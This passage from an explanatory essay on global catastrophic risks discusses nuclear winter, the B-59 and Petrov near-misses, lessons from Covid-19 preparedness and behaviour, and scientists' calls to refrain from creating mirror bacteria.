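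Atwood and Winkie's *US and China discussing reciprocal nuclear site visits* (2026) reports that the United States is pressing China to let each country visit the other's nuclear sites. But the Arms Control Association's *A New Start, or More False Promises on Nuclear Disarmament?* (2026) points out that there are still no negotiations with either Russia or China on nuclear limits.

### Did nuclear winter frighten the leaders of the 1980s?

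Although the danger of nuclear weapons was well known, part of it went unnoticed for decades. The physicist Max Tegmark's essay *Nuclear War from a Cosmic Perspective* (2015) points out that people discovered the weapons might cause a nuclear winter only about four decades after the first ones were built. The idea is that burning cities would send soot into the stratosphere, above the rain that would otherwise wash it out. Sunlight would warm the soot and lift it higher, and the soot could leave the ground dark and cold for years. Harvests would then fail even in countries that were not bombed.

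The astronomer Carl Sagan and four colleagues published the theory of nuclear winter in late 1983. Sagan argued that even an attack that destroyed all the enemy's weapons would be suicidal, because the smoke would ruin the attacker's own harvests. Researchers now call this "self-assured destruction".

Some evidence suggests that the theory of nuclear winter influenced the American and Soviet leaders. Former Soviet leader Mikhail Gorbachev said in a 2000 interview that knowing about nuclear winter had been a great stimulus to act. President Ronald Reagan mentioned it to the *New York Times* in February 1985 and compared it to the year without a summer after a huge volcanic eruption in the nineteenth century. Reagan and Gorbachev met that November and jointly declared that a nuclear war could not be won. Two years later, they signed a treaty eliminating a class of missiles.

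The timing suggests that nuclear winter doesn't deserve much of the credit. Reagan said in a radio address in April 1982, a year and a half before Sagan's group published, that a nuclear war could not be won and must never be fought. He wrote in his diary that *The Day After*, a television film about a nuclear attack on Kansas, left him greatly depressed, but the film was mostly about blast and radiation. Gorbachev was trying to rescue an ailing economy and, from April 1986, dealing with the Chernobyl reactor accident. In 1985 the Pentagon told Congress that nuclear winter strengthened the case for its existing policies, including missile defence.

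Gorbachev's testimony is the best available evidence, but he gave it more than a decade after the decisions, and as a politician he had a strong reason to remember acting for the good of humanity. The prospect of nuclear winter probably strengthened a fear that both men already had, but it is hard to find a decision that would clearly have been different without it.

### What leaders know about nuclear winter now

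Scientists still disagree about how bad a nuclear winter would be. Xia and colleagues (2022) modeled how different amounts of soot would affect the climate, crops and fisheries. They estimated that about 255 million people would starve within two years of a war between India and Pakistan with 100 small weapons, which would produce 5 million tonnes of soot, and more than five billion after a war between the United States and Russia, which would produce 150 million tonnes. They assumed that countries would stop trading food and that most people would not find enough new sources of it in time.

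Reisner and colleagues (2018), at the Los Alamos weapons laboratory, simulated a fire after a small nuclear explosion. Most of the soot stayed too low in the atmosphere to last, so they thought a limited nuclear war was highly unlikely to cause significant global cooling. Alan Robock, who also worked on the 2022 famine study, and colleagues objected that the simulation covered less than an hour of the fire and that its target was an American suburb, with much less to burn than a dense Asian city.

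The two results don't strictly contradict each other, because Xia and colleagues calculated the effects of a given amount of soot reaching the stratosphere, while Reisner and colleagues studied whether it would get there. The Los Alamos study was also about a regional war, so it doesn't show that a war between the United States and Russia would be harmless to the climate. But the worst case in the famine study assumes 4,400 explosions, more than the 4,012 warheads that SIPRI estimated were deployed worldwide in January 2026. The largest scenario in the National Academies' *Potential Environmental Effects of Nuclear War* (2025), a review requested by the US Congress, has 2,000 explosions.

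The review found that researchers know too little about what would burn in a modern city, how the fires would spread, how high the smoke would rise and how much of it rain would remove, and it did not say which side was right. *Impacts of Nuclear War on Human Health from Changed Surface Ultraviolet Radiation* (2026) finds that damage to the ozone layer after a war between India and Pakistan would cause thousands of extra skin cancer deaths in the United States, China and Russia. That estimate also assumes 5 million tonnes of soot, so it is uncertain for the same reasons.

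*How Would Nuclear War Affect Climate?* (Ross, 2025) points out that university scientists have mostly supported the theory and weapons laboratories have mostly attacked it, and attributes this partly to institutional interests. That is a reason for the two groups to work together, which they rarely do, but it doesn't show which group is right about the rain. More worryingly, Ross reports that the Pentagon's assessments have covered only immediate effects such as blast and local fallout. A United Nations panel is due to publish its own study in 2027.

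Uncertainty about nuclear winter hardly matters for most decisions, because retaliation alone would be ruinous. It matters most to a leader who thinks a surprise attack could destroy nearly all of the enemy's weapons. Nuclear winter might then be the only reason left not to attack, and a leader who wanted to dismiss it could find respectable scientists who doubt it.

### The submarine B-59

On 27 October 1962, at the height of the Cuban missile crisis, American destroyers surrounded a Soviet submarine, B-59, in the Atlantic. Moscow had sent four such submarines towards Cuba, each with a nuclear torpedo about as powerful as the Hiroshima bomb. The Americans did not know about the torpedoes. They dropped small practice charges to signal the submarine to surface. Washington had described this signal to Moscow a few days earlier, but the description apparently never reached the crew.

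The submarine's batteries were almost flat, the temperature inside was above 45°C, and sailors were fainting from the bad air. The crew had lost radio contact with Moscow. Vadim Orlov, an intelligence officer on board, recalled that the captain, Valentin Savitsky, decided that war might already have begun and ordered the nuclear torpedo made ready. Vasily Arkhipov, the chief of staff of the submarine brigade, happened to be travelling on B-59. He and the political officer calmed Savitsky down, and the submarine surfaced.

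Serhii Plokhy's history *Nuclear Folly* (2021) describes another dangerous moment just afterwards. American aircraft flew low over the submarine, firing and dropping flares. The captain, Savitsky, thought this was an attack and ordered the crew to dive and prepare the torpedo. But a signalman carrying a searchlight got stuck in the hatch and delayed Savitsky. Arkhipov, who was still outside, saw that a destroyer was signalling an apology, and Savitsky cancelled the order.

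These accounts rest on decades-old memories, and some of the other submariners doubted Orlov's version. The rules may not have required Arkhipov's consent. By most accounts the captains were supposed to wait for permission from Moscow, but the torpedo had no lock to enforce this. Firing it would not necessarily have led to a general war, since Kennedy might have held back after losing some ships at sea.

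Awareness of the risk was of limited use here. Kennedy and Khrushchev were both desperate to avoid a nuclear war, and Kennedy had specifically worried about attacking a submarine. But they could not reach Savitsky and did not know what was happening on board his submarine. The signalling procedure failed, while the habit of consulting other officers probably helped. It was chance that Arkhipov was on that submarine rather than one of the other three, and that the searchlight got stuck.

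### Petrov's false alarm

Just after midnight on 26 September 1983, Lieutenant Colonel Stanislav Petrov was on duty in a bunker near Moscow when a Soviet warning satellite signalled that the United States had launched a missile, and then four more. The alarm came when Soviet leaders feared a surprise attack, three weeks after a Soviet fighter had shot down a Korean airliner, killing 269 people.

Petrov had to tell his superiors within minutes whether the alarm was real. He doubted it because he expected a real attack to involve hundreds of missiles, not five, and because he did not trust the new satellite system. The ground radars showed nothing, but missiles launched so recently would still have been below their horizon. Petrov reported a false alarm, though he later said he had thought the odds were about even. Investigators concluded that the satellite had mistaken sunlight reflected from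 high clouds for missile flames.

Petrov could not launch anything himself, so it is an exaggeration to say that he alone prevented a war. Pavel Podvig, who studies Russia's nuclear forces, has argued that Soviet commanders would have wanted confirmation from radar before they retaliated, in which case procedure would probably have prevented a war even if Petrov had reported an attack. Bruce Blair, a former American missile officer, thought that leaders with only a couple of minutes to decide might have retaliated without confirmation. If so, a great deal depended on who was on duty. Petrov believed that his colleagues, who unlike him had a purely military education, might well have passed on the alarm.

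Petrov's general awareness of what nuclear war would mean no doubt made him reluctant to report an attack, but his specific knowledge of how the satellites worked and what an American attack would look like helped him most. Fear of nuclear war had also helped create the danger, since the Soviet Union built the satellites and kept missiles ready to launch on short notice because it feared a surprise attack.

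### Eighty years without nuclear war

*Too Close for Comfort* (2014), a study from the London institute Chatham House, describes thirteen occasions on which people came close to using nuclear weapons. What they imply about the risk depends on how close they came. If each had a 5% chance of ending in nuclear war, there was only about an even chance of getting through all thirteen:

0.95¹³ ≈ 0.51

If each had a 1% chance, the figure rises to 88%. Nobody knows which is closer to the truth, because every incident ended safely.

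People often cite the long peace as evidence that the risk is low. The formula that Snyder-Beattie and colleagues applied to natural extinction can test this, with r as the yearly risk of nuclear war and T as 80 years. The last column below shows how confident someone should be in each rate after those 80 years if they first thought the three rates equally likely.

| Yearly risk | Chance of 80 years without nuclear war | Confidence afterwards |
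|---|---|---|
| 0.1% | 92% | 58.8% |
| 1% | 45% | 28.5% |
| 2% | 20% | 12.7% |

Eighty years without nuclear war is too short a period to show much about whether the yearly risk is 0.1% or 1%. The chance of avoiding war for that long is 92% at the lower rate and 45% at the higher, so this evidence favours the lower rate by only about two to one. Someone who updated on it would still put the chance of nuclear war in the next 80 years at about 30%. It would take about 330 years of peace to favour the lower rate by twenty to one.

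The calculation wrongly assumes that the risk is constant. Kennedy reportedly put the chance of war during the Cuban missile crisis at between one in three and even. A single crisis with a one in three chance of nuclear war is as dangerous as 80 years at 0.5% a year. The average risk therefore depends mostly on how often such crises occur, and the quiet years between them provide little information about that. Survivorship bias distorts this record less than it would a record of extinctions, because most nuclear wars would leave many people alive to record them.

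The record arguably shows that restraint works. The United States lost in Vietnam and the Soviet Union failed in Afghanistan without using nuclear weapons, although neither opponent could have retaliated with them. The political scientist Nina Tannenwald attributes such restraint largely to a taboo that developed after 1945. When India and Pakistan fought in May 2025, India struck Pakistani bases that probably had nuclear roles, and SIPRI reports that both sides then took steps to avoid escalation.

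The other reading is that humanity has been lucky. Robert McNamara, who was US defence secretary during the missile crisis, came to believe that luck had prevented a nuclear war. The B-59 and Petrov incidents support this view, since a different person in either post might have acted differently.

Both readings are probably right, but about different ways a war could start. Leaders have been very reluctant to start a nuclear war on purpose, in large part because they understand the consequences. That awareness gives far less protection against a war that starts because somebody wrongly believes the other side has already attacked, since knowing how terrible nuclear war would be doesn't help anyone find out whether it has begun.

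## The Covid-19 pandemic

A pandemic takes weeks or months to spread, so people can see it coming and change what they do, whereas an officer responding to a missile alarm has only a few minutes to think. Covid-19 also followed years of specific warnings, which makes it a good test of how people treat a danger they know about. It killed about 22 million people, or 0.3% of humanity, far below the 10% that often defines a global catastrophe, so it was not a test of human survival.

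One of the clearest warnings came about three months before the outbreak, in the Global Preparedness Monitoring Board's *A World at Risk* (2019). The board was a group of political leaders, agency heads and experts convened by the World Bank and the World Health Organization (WHO). It saw a real threat that a fast-moving respiratory disease would kill 50 to 80 million people, and wrote that "the world is not prepared." Earlier panels had made recommendations after the 2009 flu pandemic and the 2014–2016 Ebola epidemic, but governments had carried out many of them poorly or not at all. The board blamed "a cycle of panic and neglect" and set targets for September 2020, but by the end of that month the official death toll from Covid-19 had reached one million.

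### Did preparedness scores predict anything?

In October 2019 the Nuclear Threat Initiative (NTI), an American non-profit organisation, and the Johns Hopkins Center for Health Security published the first Global Health Security Index. It scored 195 countries from 0 to 100 on how well they could prevent, detect and respond to outbreaks. The average score was 40.2, and NTI's *Inaugural Global Health Security Index Finds No Country Is Prepared for Epidemics* (2019) reported that no country was fully prepared.

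The United States ranked first in the 2019 Global Health Security Index, with a score of 83.5, but later reported more Covid-19 deaths than any other country. NTI's *Risky Business* blog argued that capacity is not enough if a government fails to use it, and noted that the index had also ranked the United States 175th for access to healthcare and given it a score of zero for public confidence in government.

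Abbey, Khalifa and colleagues (2020), in *The Global Health Security Index is not predictive of coronavirus pandemic responses*, found that the index's scores did not predict how well the mostly rich countries of the OECD did in the pandemic. Goldschmidt (2022), in *The Global Health Security Index*, found that in large European countries higher scores at first went with higher death rates. The correlation was +0.52, on a scale where 0 means no relationship and 1 a perfect one. By July 2021 it had reversed to −0.55, meaning that higher scores went with lower death rates.

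Part of the trouble was that well-prepared countries count their dead more completely. Ledesma, Papanicolas and colleagues (2024), in *Pandemic preparedness improves national-level SARS-CoV-2 infection and mortality data completeness*, estimate that high-income countries reported about 75% of their Covid-19 deaths and sub-Saharan Africa about 9%. If two countries each lost 1,000 people per million but reported deaths at these different rates, the high-income country's reported death rate would be about eight times higher. Rich countries also have older populations, and Covid-19 mostly killed old people.

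Studies that correct for both problems still disagree. *Pandemic preparedness and COVID-19* (Bollyky, Hulland and colleagues, 2022) compared 177 countries and found that preparedness scores were not meaningfully associated with infection rates or with the share of infected people who died. *Evaluation of the Global Health Security Index as a predictor of COVID-19* (Ledesma, Isaac and colleagues, 2023) compared 183 countries and found that those with higher scores had fewer deaths for their age structure. However, this result disappeared when the researchers used the WHO's or *The Economist*'s estimates of deaths. Some of the researchers also work for NTI.

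Their correlations for individual parts of the index are more revealing than the total. A negative number means that countries with higher scores had fewer deaths:

| Part of the index | Correlation with age-adjusted deaths |
|---|---|
| Government effectiveness | −0.60 |
| Capacity of clinics and hospitals | −0.41 |
| Whole index | −0.39 |
| Emergency planning | −0.27 |
| Practising the response plans | −0.12 |
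| Emergency response operations | −0.03 |

Competent government was a better predictor of a country's outcomes than preparations specifically for outbreaks. *Structural gradients in excess mortality during and after the COVID-19 pandemic* (Jang, Choi and colleagues, 2026) supports this. Across 59 countries, higher scores on a preparedness index went with fewer deaths in 2020 and 2021, but the relationship was weaker among rich countries alone and among poorer countries alone. The index probably mainly measured wealth and good government. This doesn't prove that pandemic plans are useless, because few countries had good plans and some that did ignored them.

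Trust mattered too. Bollyky and colleagues estimate that if people everywhere had trusted one another at least as much as Danes do, there might have been 40% fewer infections, assuming that higher trust caused lower infection rates.

### The Morituri Nolumus Mori effect

Governments had prepared badly, but many then acted more forcefully than well-informed observers expected. Sammy Martin drew on this in *Coronavirus as a test-run for X-risks*, a June 2020 online essay about what the pandemic implied for existential risks. Martin argued that people and governments react strongly to imminent danger, even though they plan for it as poorly as pessimists believe and lose interest once it recedes. Martin named this effect "Morituri Nolumus Mori", mock Latin from a Terry Pratchett novel for "we who are about to die don't want to". Schubert commented that people do often underestimate responses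 to disaster and pointed to sleepwalk bias, which Martin then described as the mirror image of the effect.

Martin's evidence was a collection of predictions that had turned out too gloomy:

- On 1 March 2020 the computer engineer Wei Dai predicted that the virus would infect half the world and kill 190 to 760 million people.
- On 19 March the economist Robin Hanson warned governments not to expect much if they copied only a few surface features of China's policy. Within two months New Zealand, Germany and others had suppressed their first outbreaks by doing roughly that.
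- Behavioural scientists advising the British government were almost certain that people would not obey a strict lockdown. Compliance was higher than they expected.

The forecast of 190 to 760 million deaths was 9 to 34 times too high. WHO's *World Health Statistics 2026* (2026) estimates 22.1 million excess deaths from 2020 to 2023, meaning deaths beyond those expected from earlier trends. Governments reported only 7.0 million deaths from Covid-19.

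Most of that error was about the virus rather than about people. Half the world was 3.9 billion people, so the forecast implied that 5–20% of those infected would die. Ledesma and colleagues cite an estimate that the virus infected over 40% of humanity in its first two years. For the same two years, CIDRAP's *WHO notes 15 million excess deaths over 2 COVID years* gives an earlier WHO estimate of about 15 million excess deaths, or around 0.5% of the people infected. The forecast was therefore nearly right about the number of infections but overestimated the share of infected people who would die by a factor of 10 to 40.

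Martin accepted that early data had exaggerated how many patients would need a hospital, and thought that about 2% of infected people would have died if hospitals had been entirely unable to cope. Applied to half the world, that gives:

3.9 billion × 2% = 78 million deaths

So correcting the medical mistake alone lowers the forecast to 78 million deaths. We can still credit human effort with saving roughly 56 million lives, the difference between 78 million and 22 million.

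Caution did much of this by postponing infections. It kept most hospitals working and gave scientists time to make vaccines, which people outside clinical trials began to receive on 8 December 2020. Ghani and colleagues (2022) modelled the vaccines' benefit in *Global impact of the first year of COVID-19 vaccination*, and CBS News' *COVID-19 vaccines saved nearly 20 million lives in a year, study says* (2022) reports their estimate. Without vaccines people would presumably have stayed careful for longer, so nobody can simply add those 20 million to the lives saved by caution. The vaccines also count somewhat against the claim that people plan poorly, because scientists could make some of them so quickly only because of decades of earlier research.

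Martin chose predictions because they had failed, so they don't show that forecasters are usually too pessimistic. Some of the predictions were too optimistic. According to Martin, superforecasters and the forecasting site Metaculus consistently expected fewer than 10 million deaths. That was right for reported deaths, but excess deaths were more than twice as high.

The essay also came out before excess deaths peaked at 10.4 million in 2021, when everybody knew about the virus and many people could get a vaccine. WHO attributes the peak to deadlier variants such as Delta and the strain on health systems. Martin said that the reaction fades without an imminent threat, but in 2021 the reaction was no longer enough even though the threat remained.

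### How caution holds infections level

Early in the pandemic each infected person passed the virus to three or four others on average. Epidemiologists call this number R₀ when nobody is taking precautions, and R once behaviour or immunity has changed it. If R is above 1, infections grow, and if it is below 1, they shrink. By spring 2020 R was close to 1 in the United States, and the blogger Scott Alexander remarked that this was a suspiciously exact place for it to settle. A feedback loop would explain it:

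1. R is above 1, so infections rise.
2. People hear about full hospitals and stay at home, and governments close schools and bars. R drops below 1.
3. Infections fall and the news improves. People go out again and governments lift the rules.
4. R climbs back above 1, and infections start to rise again.

A thermostat keeps a room near one temperature in much the same way. In a later update, Martin noted that R in the United States had swung around 1 in a clear cycle. The loop doesn't need a government plan, since in many places people stopped going out before any lockdown began. But planning can improve on it. European lockdowns pushed R down to between 0.6 and 0.8, and in Wuhan, where the outbreak started, it fell to 0.4.

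The loop limits growth, but it does not choose a low level at which to stop it. If R is exactly 1 when a country has 10,000 new infections a day, it will go on having 10,000 a day. The level depends on how quickly people react. If infections double every three days, waiting two weeks multiplies them by:

2^(14/3) ≈ 25

After two weeks of waiting, a country that could have held infections at 1,000 a day will be holding them at 25,000. Infections also take longer to fall than to rise. If R is 0.7 and each round of infection takes five days, infections halve about every ten days, so a lockdown would need more than six weeks to bring them back to 1,000 a day.

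### A faster or deadlier disease

Martin suggested that the late reaction would have worked perfectly against a virus with an R₀ of 1.5 to 2, and would clearly have failed against one with an R₀ of 8. A rough calculation supports this. Suppose that each level of caution removes the same share of infections whatever the disease, and take 3.5 as the R₀ of the original coronavirus. R would then be:

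| R₀ of the disease | American-style caution | European lockdown | Wuhan lockdown |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1.75 | 0.5 | 0.35 | 0.2 |
| 3.5 (Covid-19 in 2020) | 1.0 | 0.7 | 0.4 |
| 8 | 2.3 | 1.6 | 0.9 |

With an R₀ of 8, only measures as strict as Wuhan's would shrink the outbreak, and they would barely do so. Faster spread also makes delay more harmful. If infections doubled every day and a half, they would grow about 650-fold during a two-week delay.

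A deadlier disease should frighten people more, so they should become careful when fewer of them are infected. Suppose that people in a city of a million become careful once one person a day is dying. Infections will level off at about 200 a day if the disease kills 0.5% of those infected, and at two a day if it kills 50%, with one death a day in both cases. This is perhaps the most encouraging implication of Martin's argument, but it assumes that people see the deaths soon after the infections that cause them. HIV spread for decades before doctors noticed it, and an engineered organism might also spread widely before it made anyone ill.

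One reader of Martin's essay raised a more general objection, that staying at home worked so well because it was selfish. It protected the person who did it, and slowing the epidemic was a side effect. That would explain why governments did so little in January and February 2020, when acting early would have helped everyone but no frightened individual was demanding it. If this is right, the pandemic is weak evidence about how people would respond to dangers they can't escape by looking after themselves, such as a nuclear winter. Martin also suspected that people respond well to disease because they have some memory of epidemics and an instinctive disgust at contagion, and that an unfamiliar technology might not frighten them in the same way.

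The loop also depends on honest information. King's College London's *Data manipulation concealed true human cost of pandemic, study finds* (2026) reports that more than half of the world's governments may have manipulated official data to hide the toll. People who see a falsely low death count will relax too early.

### The preparedness paradox

When prevention works, the danger looks small and the effort looks like an overreaction. In March 2020, the philosopher Anders Sandberg predicted in *Pandemic ethics* that this "preparedness paradox" would distort memories of Covid-19. If distancing worked, he expected people to underestimate the disease and blame their leaders for wrecking the economy out of fear. If it failed, he expected people to blame their leaders for wrecking it for nothing.

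The same thing had already happened with the year-2000 computer problem. Programmers worked hard to fix it, and many people now remember it as a hoax. Even after the repairs, American spy satellites stopped working, and more than 150 pregnant women received wrong results from a test for Down's syndrome. These faults were hardly catastrophes, but they suggest that the problem was real.

The paradox also gives anyone who has raised a false alarm a convenient excuse. Sandberg tells the joke about a man who scatters paper in the street to scare off tigers and cites the absence of tigers as proof that it works. People can tell an averted disaster from an imaginary one only if they can see a place where nobody acted in time, and Covid-19 provided several. The virus reached Bergamo, in northern Italy, before people knew to be careful, and deaths there in March 2020 were several times the usual number.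 Someone in a lightly affected country could look at Bergamo and see what the precautions had been for. A danger that could strike only once and everywhere would allow no such comparison.

People who survive a danger can also come to underestimate it. Sandberg cites research on hurricanes which found that people who had been through one unharmed tended to think the next would be less likely and less severe. Many of them had been on the edge of the storm and believed they had experienced its full force. People who came through Covid-19 might underestimate future pandemics in the same way.

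### What governments did afterwards

People mostly forgot earlier outbreaks. The 1918 flu killed tens of millions, but almost no monuments commemorate it. Chinese live-animal markets stayed open after the SARS outbreak of 2002–2004, caused by a related coronavirus, although, as Sandberg notes, even undergraduate textbooks mentioned the risk of a recurrence.

This time governments negotiated a legally binding treaty, the Pandemic Agreement, which WHO says its members adopted on 20 May 2025. But it cannot take effect until they agree on an annex about sharing pathogens. Under the annex, a country that finds a dangerous new virus would quickly hand over samples and genetic sequences, and in return it would get a fair share of the vaccines, tests and drugs that companies develop from them. Negotiators have been working on the annex since July 2025 and missed their first deadline in May 2026.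 WHO's *Member States reiterate commitment to finalize Pandemic Agreement PABS Annex* (2026) gives the new target as May 2027, after which 60 countries must still ratify the agreement.

The dispute is over access to pathogens and how to share the benefits from them. Cullinan (2026), in *Seasoned French Diplomat Returns To Lead Pandemic Annex Talks*, reports that African countries want the two to carry equal weight. They propose that countries or regions keep control of samples and data, and that manufacturers sign a benefit-sharing contract before using them. Some negotiators think companies could get the genetic sequences elsewhere, which would weaken the bargain. Pakistan answered that countries will share quickly only when they "can see what comes back".

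Ramakrishnan (2026), in *WHO Member States proceed carefully with PABS negotiations*, adds that in September governments had not settled which pathogens the annex would cover, or which laboratories and databases would take part. News.at's *WHO meldet Fortschritte bei Verhandlungen über Pandemie-Abkommen* (2026) quotes a co-chair who saw considerable progress on both access and benefits during two more weeks of talks in November.

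None of these governments doubts that another pandemic could come. The Global Preparedness Monitoring Board asked for the same thing in its 2019 warning: a system for sharing genetic sequences immediately and for sharing scarce medical supplies. Governments understood the need before Covid-19 and understand it better now, but each still wants a guarantee that others will not take its samples and leave it without vaccines.

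Funding has also become scarcer. In May 2025 the WHO's members approved a budget of $4.2 billion for 2026–27, about a fifth less than the original proposal. In January 2026 the United States, long the WHO's largest donor, left the organization. The American health department had cancelled 22 projects on mRNA vaccines, the type that reached people fastest in 2020, in August 2025. Yukiko Nakatani, a senior WHO official, spoke in 2026 of a "worsening health financing crisis".

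Surveillance deteriorated even before the pandemic had ended. For every Covid-19 death that governments reported, there was nearly one additional excess death in 2020 and about nine by 2023. The WHO attributes this largely to under-reporting as countries tested less. Even basic records are poor, and the WHO has meaningful information on the cause of death for only about 12 million of the roughly 61 million people who died in 2023. In much of the world, a new disease could kill many people before anyone noticed the danger.

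## Mirror life and biological weapons

Following the warnings before Covid-19 would have required governments to spend money preparing for something that might never happen. In December 2024 a group of scientists issued a warning that was much easier to follow, because it required only that nobody create mirror organisms, which nobody yet knew how to make. Scientists have so far largely complied. Half a century earlier, Soviet leaders knew as well as anyone what biological weapons could do, yet they signed a treaty banning such weapons and secretly built the largest biological weapons programme in history.

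### Why reversed bacteria might be dangerous

Many molecules can exist in two mirror-image forms, like a left and a right hand. Both forms have the same atoms joined in the same order, but you can't rotate one to match the other. Life uses almost only left-handed amino acids, the building blocks of proteins, and right-handed sugars, including the one in DNA. A mirror bacterium would have all of these reversed. WHO's *Questions and answers on mirror biology and mirror life* (2026) explains that ordinary life could not evolve into mirror life, because evolution works in small steps and could not reverse all of an organism's molecules at once.

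A mirror bacterium alone in a dish would probably grow normally on mirror-image nutrients. But living things recognise, attack and digest one another using molecules that have to fit together, and a mirror bacterium's molecules would be the wrong shape. Cooper and Sweere (2026), in *Microbial Primer*, describe the possible consequences. Viruses kill more bacteria than anything else, but they could not reproduce in a mirror cell because it could not read their genes. Microscopic predators might swallow mirror bacteria but be unable to digest them. The human immune system's first line of defence would probably fail to detect them, and the slower response that produces antibodies usually depends on a signal from the first. Two inherited disorders that each disable only part of the immune system kill at least 40% of patients despite aggressive treatment.

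Mirror bacteria would also have a serious handicap. Much of the food in nature would be the wrong shape for them, so they would have to live mainly on simple nutrients that have no handedness. Whether they spread would depend on whether they multiplied faster than they died. These invented figures show how much depends on the food supply:

| Per 100 cells per day | Ordinary bacteria | Mirror bacteria, some food | Mirror bacteria, little food |
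|---|---|---|---|
| New cells | 100 | 20 | 5 |
| Deaths from viruses and predators | 90 | 0 | 0 |
| Other deaths | 10 | 10 | 10 |
| Change | 0 | +10 | −5 |

In the middle column, the mirror bacteria grow a fifth as fast as ordinary ones but still double about once a week. In the last column, they die out.

Sceptics expect something like what the last column describes. In Scientific American's *Creating 'Mirror Life' Could Be Disastrous, Scientists Warn*, the biochemist Andrew Ellington objects that mirror bacteria would compete poorly and that the alarm is premature. *Mirror life at the crossroads* (Fujiwara, Aoki and colleagues, 2026) reports that the evolutionary biologist Chikara Furusawa argued at a Japanese symposium that mirror bacteria would adapt slowly because they could not pick up genes from ordinary ones. Cooper and Sweere reply that soil, fresh water and the body contain enough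 simple nutrients to support some growth.

The immune system might also cope better with mirror bacteria than the warnings suggest. Some ordinary bacteria have right-handed amino acids in their outer coats, and Imperiale and Casadevall (2026), in *Mirror microbial life and the dual use dilemma*, note that these can provoke antibodies. They conclude that mammals would have some defence, but say they would not want to rely on it for survival. Experts at a British meeting, summarised in the Government Office for Science's *Mirror life* (2025), pointed out that mirror bacteria might be unable to invade human cells. However, even slow growth inside the body could be harmful.

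Nobody can directly measure the danger of mirror bacteria without making them. The National Academies' *Mirror Image Biology* (2026) reports that speakers at an American workshop said significant evidence was lacking and expert opinion varied widely. The worst case is still unusually bad. A few existing antibiotics might work on patients, but nobody could treat whole ecosystems, and living far from other people would give little protection from bacteria that had spread through soil and water.

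### Why nobody can make them yet

Chemists can make small mirror molecules fairly easily, but large ones are very hard to make. Zhu (2025), whose laboratory in China is among the leaders in the field, writes that his group needed nearly four years to make one mirror protein fragment of about 470 amino acids. The group has been trying since 2016 to build a simplified mirror version of the ribosome, which assembles proteins in a cell, and is still years from succeeding. A bacterium has hundreds or thousands of different components, and nobody has assembled even an ordinary living cell from separate parts.

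*A Policymaker's Guide to Mirror Life* (Kalra, Nicotra and colleagues, 2026) gives the usual estimate that scientists might be able to create mirror life in 10 to 30 years, but one leading researcher at the Japanese symposium thought that even 100 years might not be enough.

### The call to stop

Scientists first warned about mirror organisms in 1992, but many of their colleagues were more excited than worried. According to *From mRNA stabilisation to mirror life*, the geneticist George Church and the writer Ed Regis proposed mirror life in their book *Regenesis* as a self-contained system that would not affect other organisms. This was a mistake, because if other organisms can't digest or infect mirror life, they can't keep it in check. People made much the same mistake about CFCs, which seemed safe because they reacted with so little.

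In 2019 the US National Science Foundation awarded two grants worth nearly $4 million to design, build and safely deploy mirror cells, according to the Congressional Research Service (2025). That year, Open Philanthropy, a large American grant-maker, began funding the biologist Kevin Esvelt to study biological risks, including those from mirror life. Ornes reports in *No one's sure if synthetic mirror life will kill us all* that somebody in Open Philanthropy's biosecurity group had suggested looking into mirror life. WHO says that nobody had assessed the risks thoroughly before. So the danger had been publicly known for 27 years while almost nobody was responsible for studying it.

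*Confronting risks of mirror life* (Adamala, Agashe and colleagues, 2024) argued that nobody should create mirror organisms, even with built-in safeguards, unless compelling evidence emerged that the dangers were not extraordinary. It also asked funders not to pay for attempts. The paper appeared in *Science* with a 299-page technical report, and its 38 signatories included two Nobel laureates, Church himself, and several people who had spent years working towards mirror life.

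Nearly 100 researchers, funders and policymakers signed a similar appeal after a meeting in California in February 2025. That June, scientists and ethicists at a conference held by the Institut Pasteur in Paris agreed that the risks were significant. The Biologist's *Danger in the mirror* reports that several American funders have said they will not support mirror life, and that Britain's main public research funder has added mirror biology to its guidance on misuse. *'Mirror life is a very, very bad idea'* (Ireland, 2026) reports that no groups were known to be trying to make mirror organisms by July 2026.

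Governments have mostly gathered advice. The United Nations Secretary-General's scientific advisers called the risks of self-replicating mirror life extraordinarily high and those of mirror molecules low. The RAND report *A U.S. Strategy to Prevent the Creation of Mirror Life* (Kalra, Crawford and colleagues, 2026) urges the United States to promise never to develop mirror life, even if it suspects others of doing so.

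This is a success for awareness, but an easy one so far. Nobody could have built mirror life in the past two years, so the fact that nobody did is weak evidence that restraint will last. The better evidence is that people changed their plans. The technical report concluded that somebody would probably create mirror life eventually if nobody objected, according to Noema's *The Doomsday Organism*, and the scientists who might have done it have given up the goal.

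### Cheap restraint and where it gets expensive

These scientists gave up little by stopping, because they had no product yet. Mirror bacteria have mainly been proposed as a way to make mirror molecules for drugs, since these molecules last longer in the body than ordinary ones, and WHO thinks chemists could probably make enough of them without bacteria. Few laboratories have the skills this research requires. Militaries also have no obvious reason to want mirror bacteria, since a weapon that spread through the world's soil would harm whoever released it. Companies racing to build advanced AI would give up far more by stopping.

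Restraint means giving up more if it covers the earlier steps toward a mirror cell. Some scientists think nobody should build a mirror ribosome, because it might lead to a living mirror cell. But Zhu thinks a mirror ribosome would greatly speed up the search for new drugs, and argues that it would be premature to restrict basic research because of such a distant danger. At the Japanese symposium, most researchers resisted any red line that might include their own work. Most also saw no problem in creating mirror cells if they were controllable, for example because they were too fragile to live outside a laboratory. Two signatories of the *Science* warning answer in Think Global Health that once anyone can build a mirror bacterium, removing its safeguards will be relatively straightforward.

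Zhu proposes that governments bring in rules against dangerous mirror organisms once somebody assembles an ordinary living cell from biological parts. Zhu expects there will still be time then, because a mirror cell is much harder to make. Kalra and colleagues reject this approach because there are few reliable early warning signs, and by the time the first mirror organism exists it may be too late to contain it. Zhu may well be right about the chemistry, but the plan also needs governments to act quickly after the checkpoint, and the unfinished annex to the Pandemic Agreement is a reason to doubt that they would. It would be safer to prohibit mirror organisms now, while few people want them, and to argue about the ribosome separately. Gérard Escher made a similar case for narrow red lines at GESDA's *Science Diplomacy Week 2026 Day 1* (2026).

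### Did the 1975 Asilomar meeting avert anything?

The February 2025 meeting took place at Asilomar, a conference centre in California, on the fiftieth anniversary of an earlier meeting there. In the early 1970s biologists had learned to join genes from different organisms, a technique called recombinant DNA. Some feared that they might accidentally create bacteria that spread cancer or resisted antibiotics. In 1974 the biochemist Paul Berg and ten colleagues asked scientists everywhere to postpone the most worrying experiments. About 150 people met at Asilomar in February 1975 and agreed that most of the work should resume, with stricter precautions for riskier experiments, but that a few experiments should still not be done.

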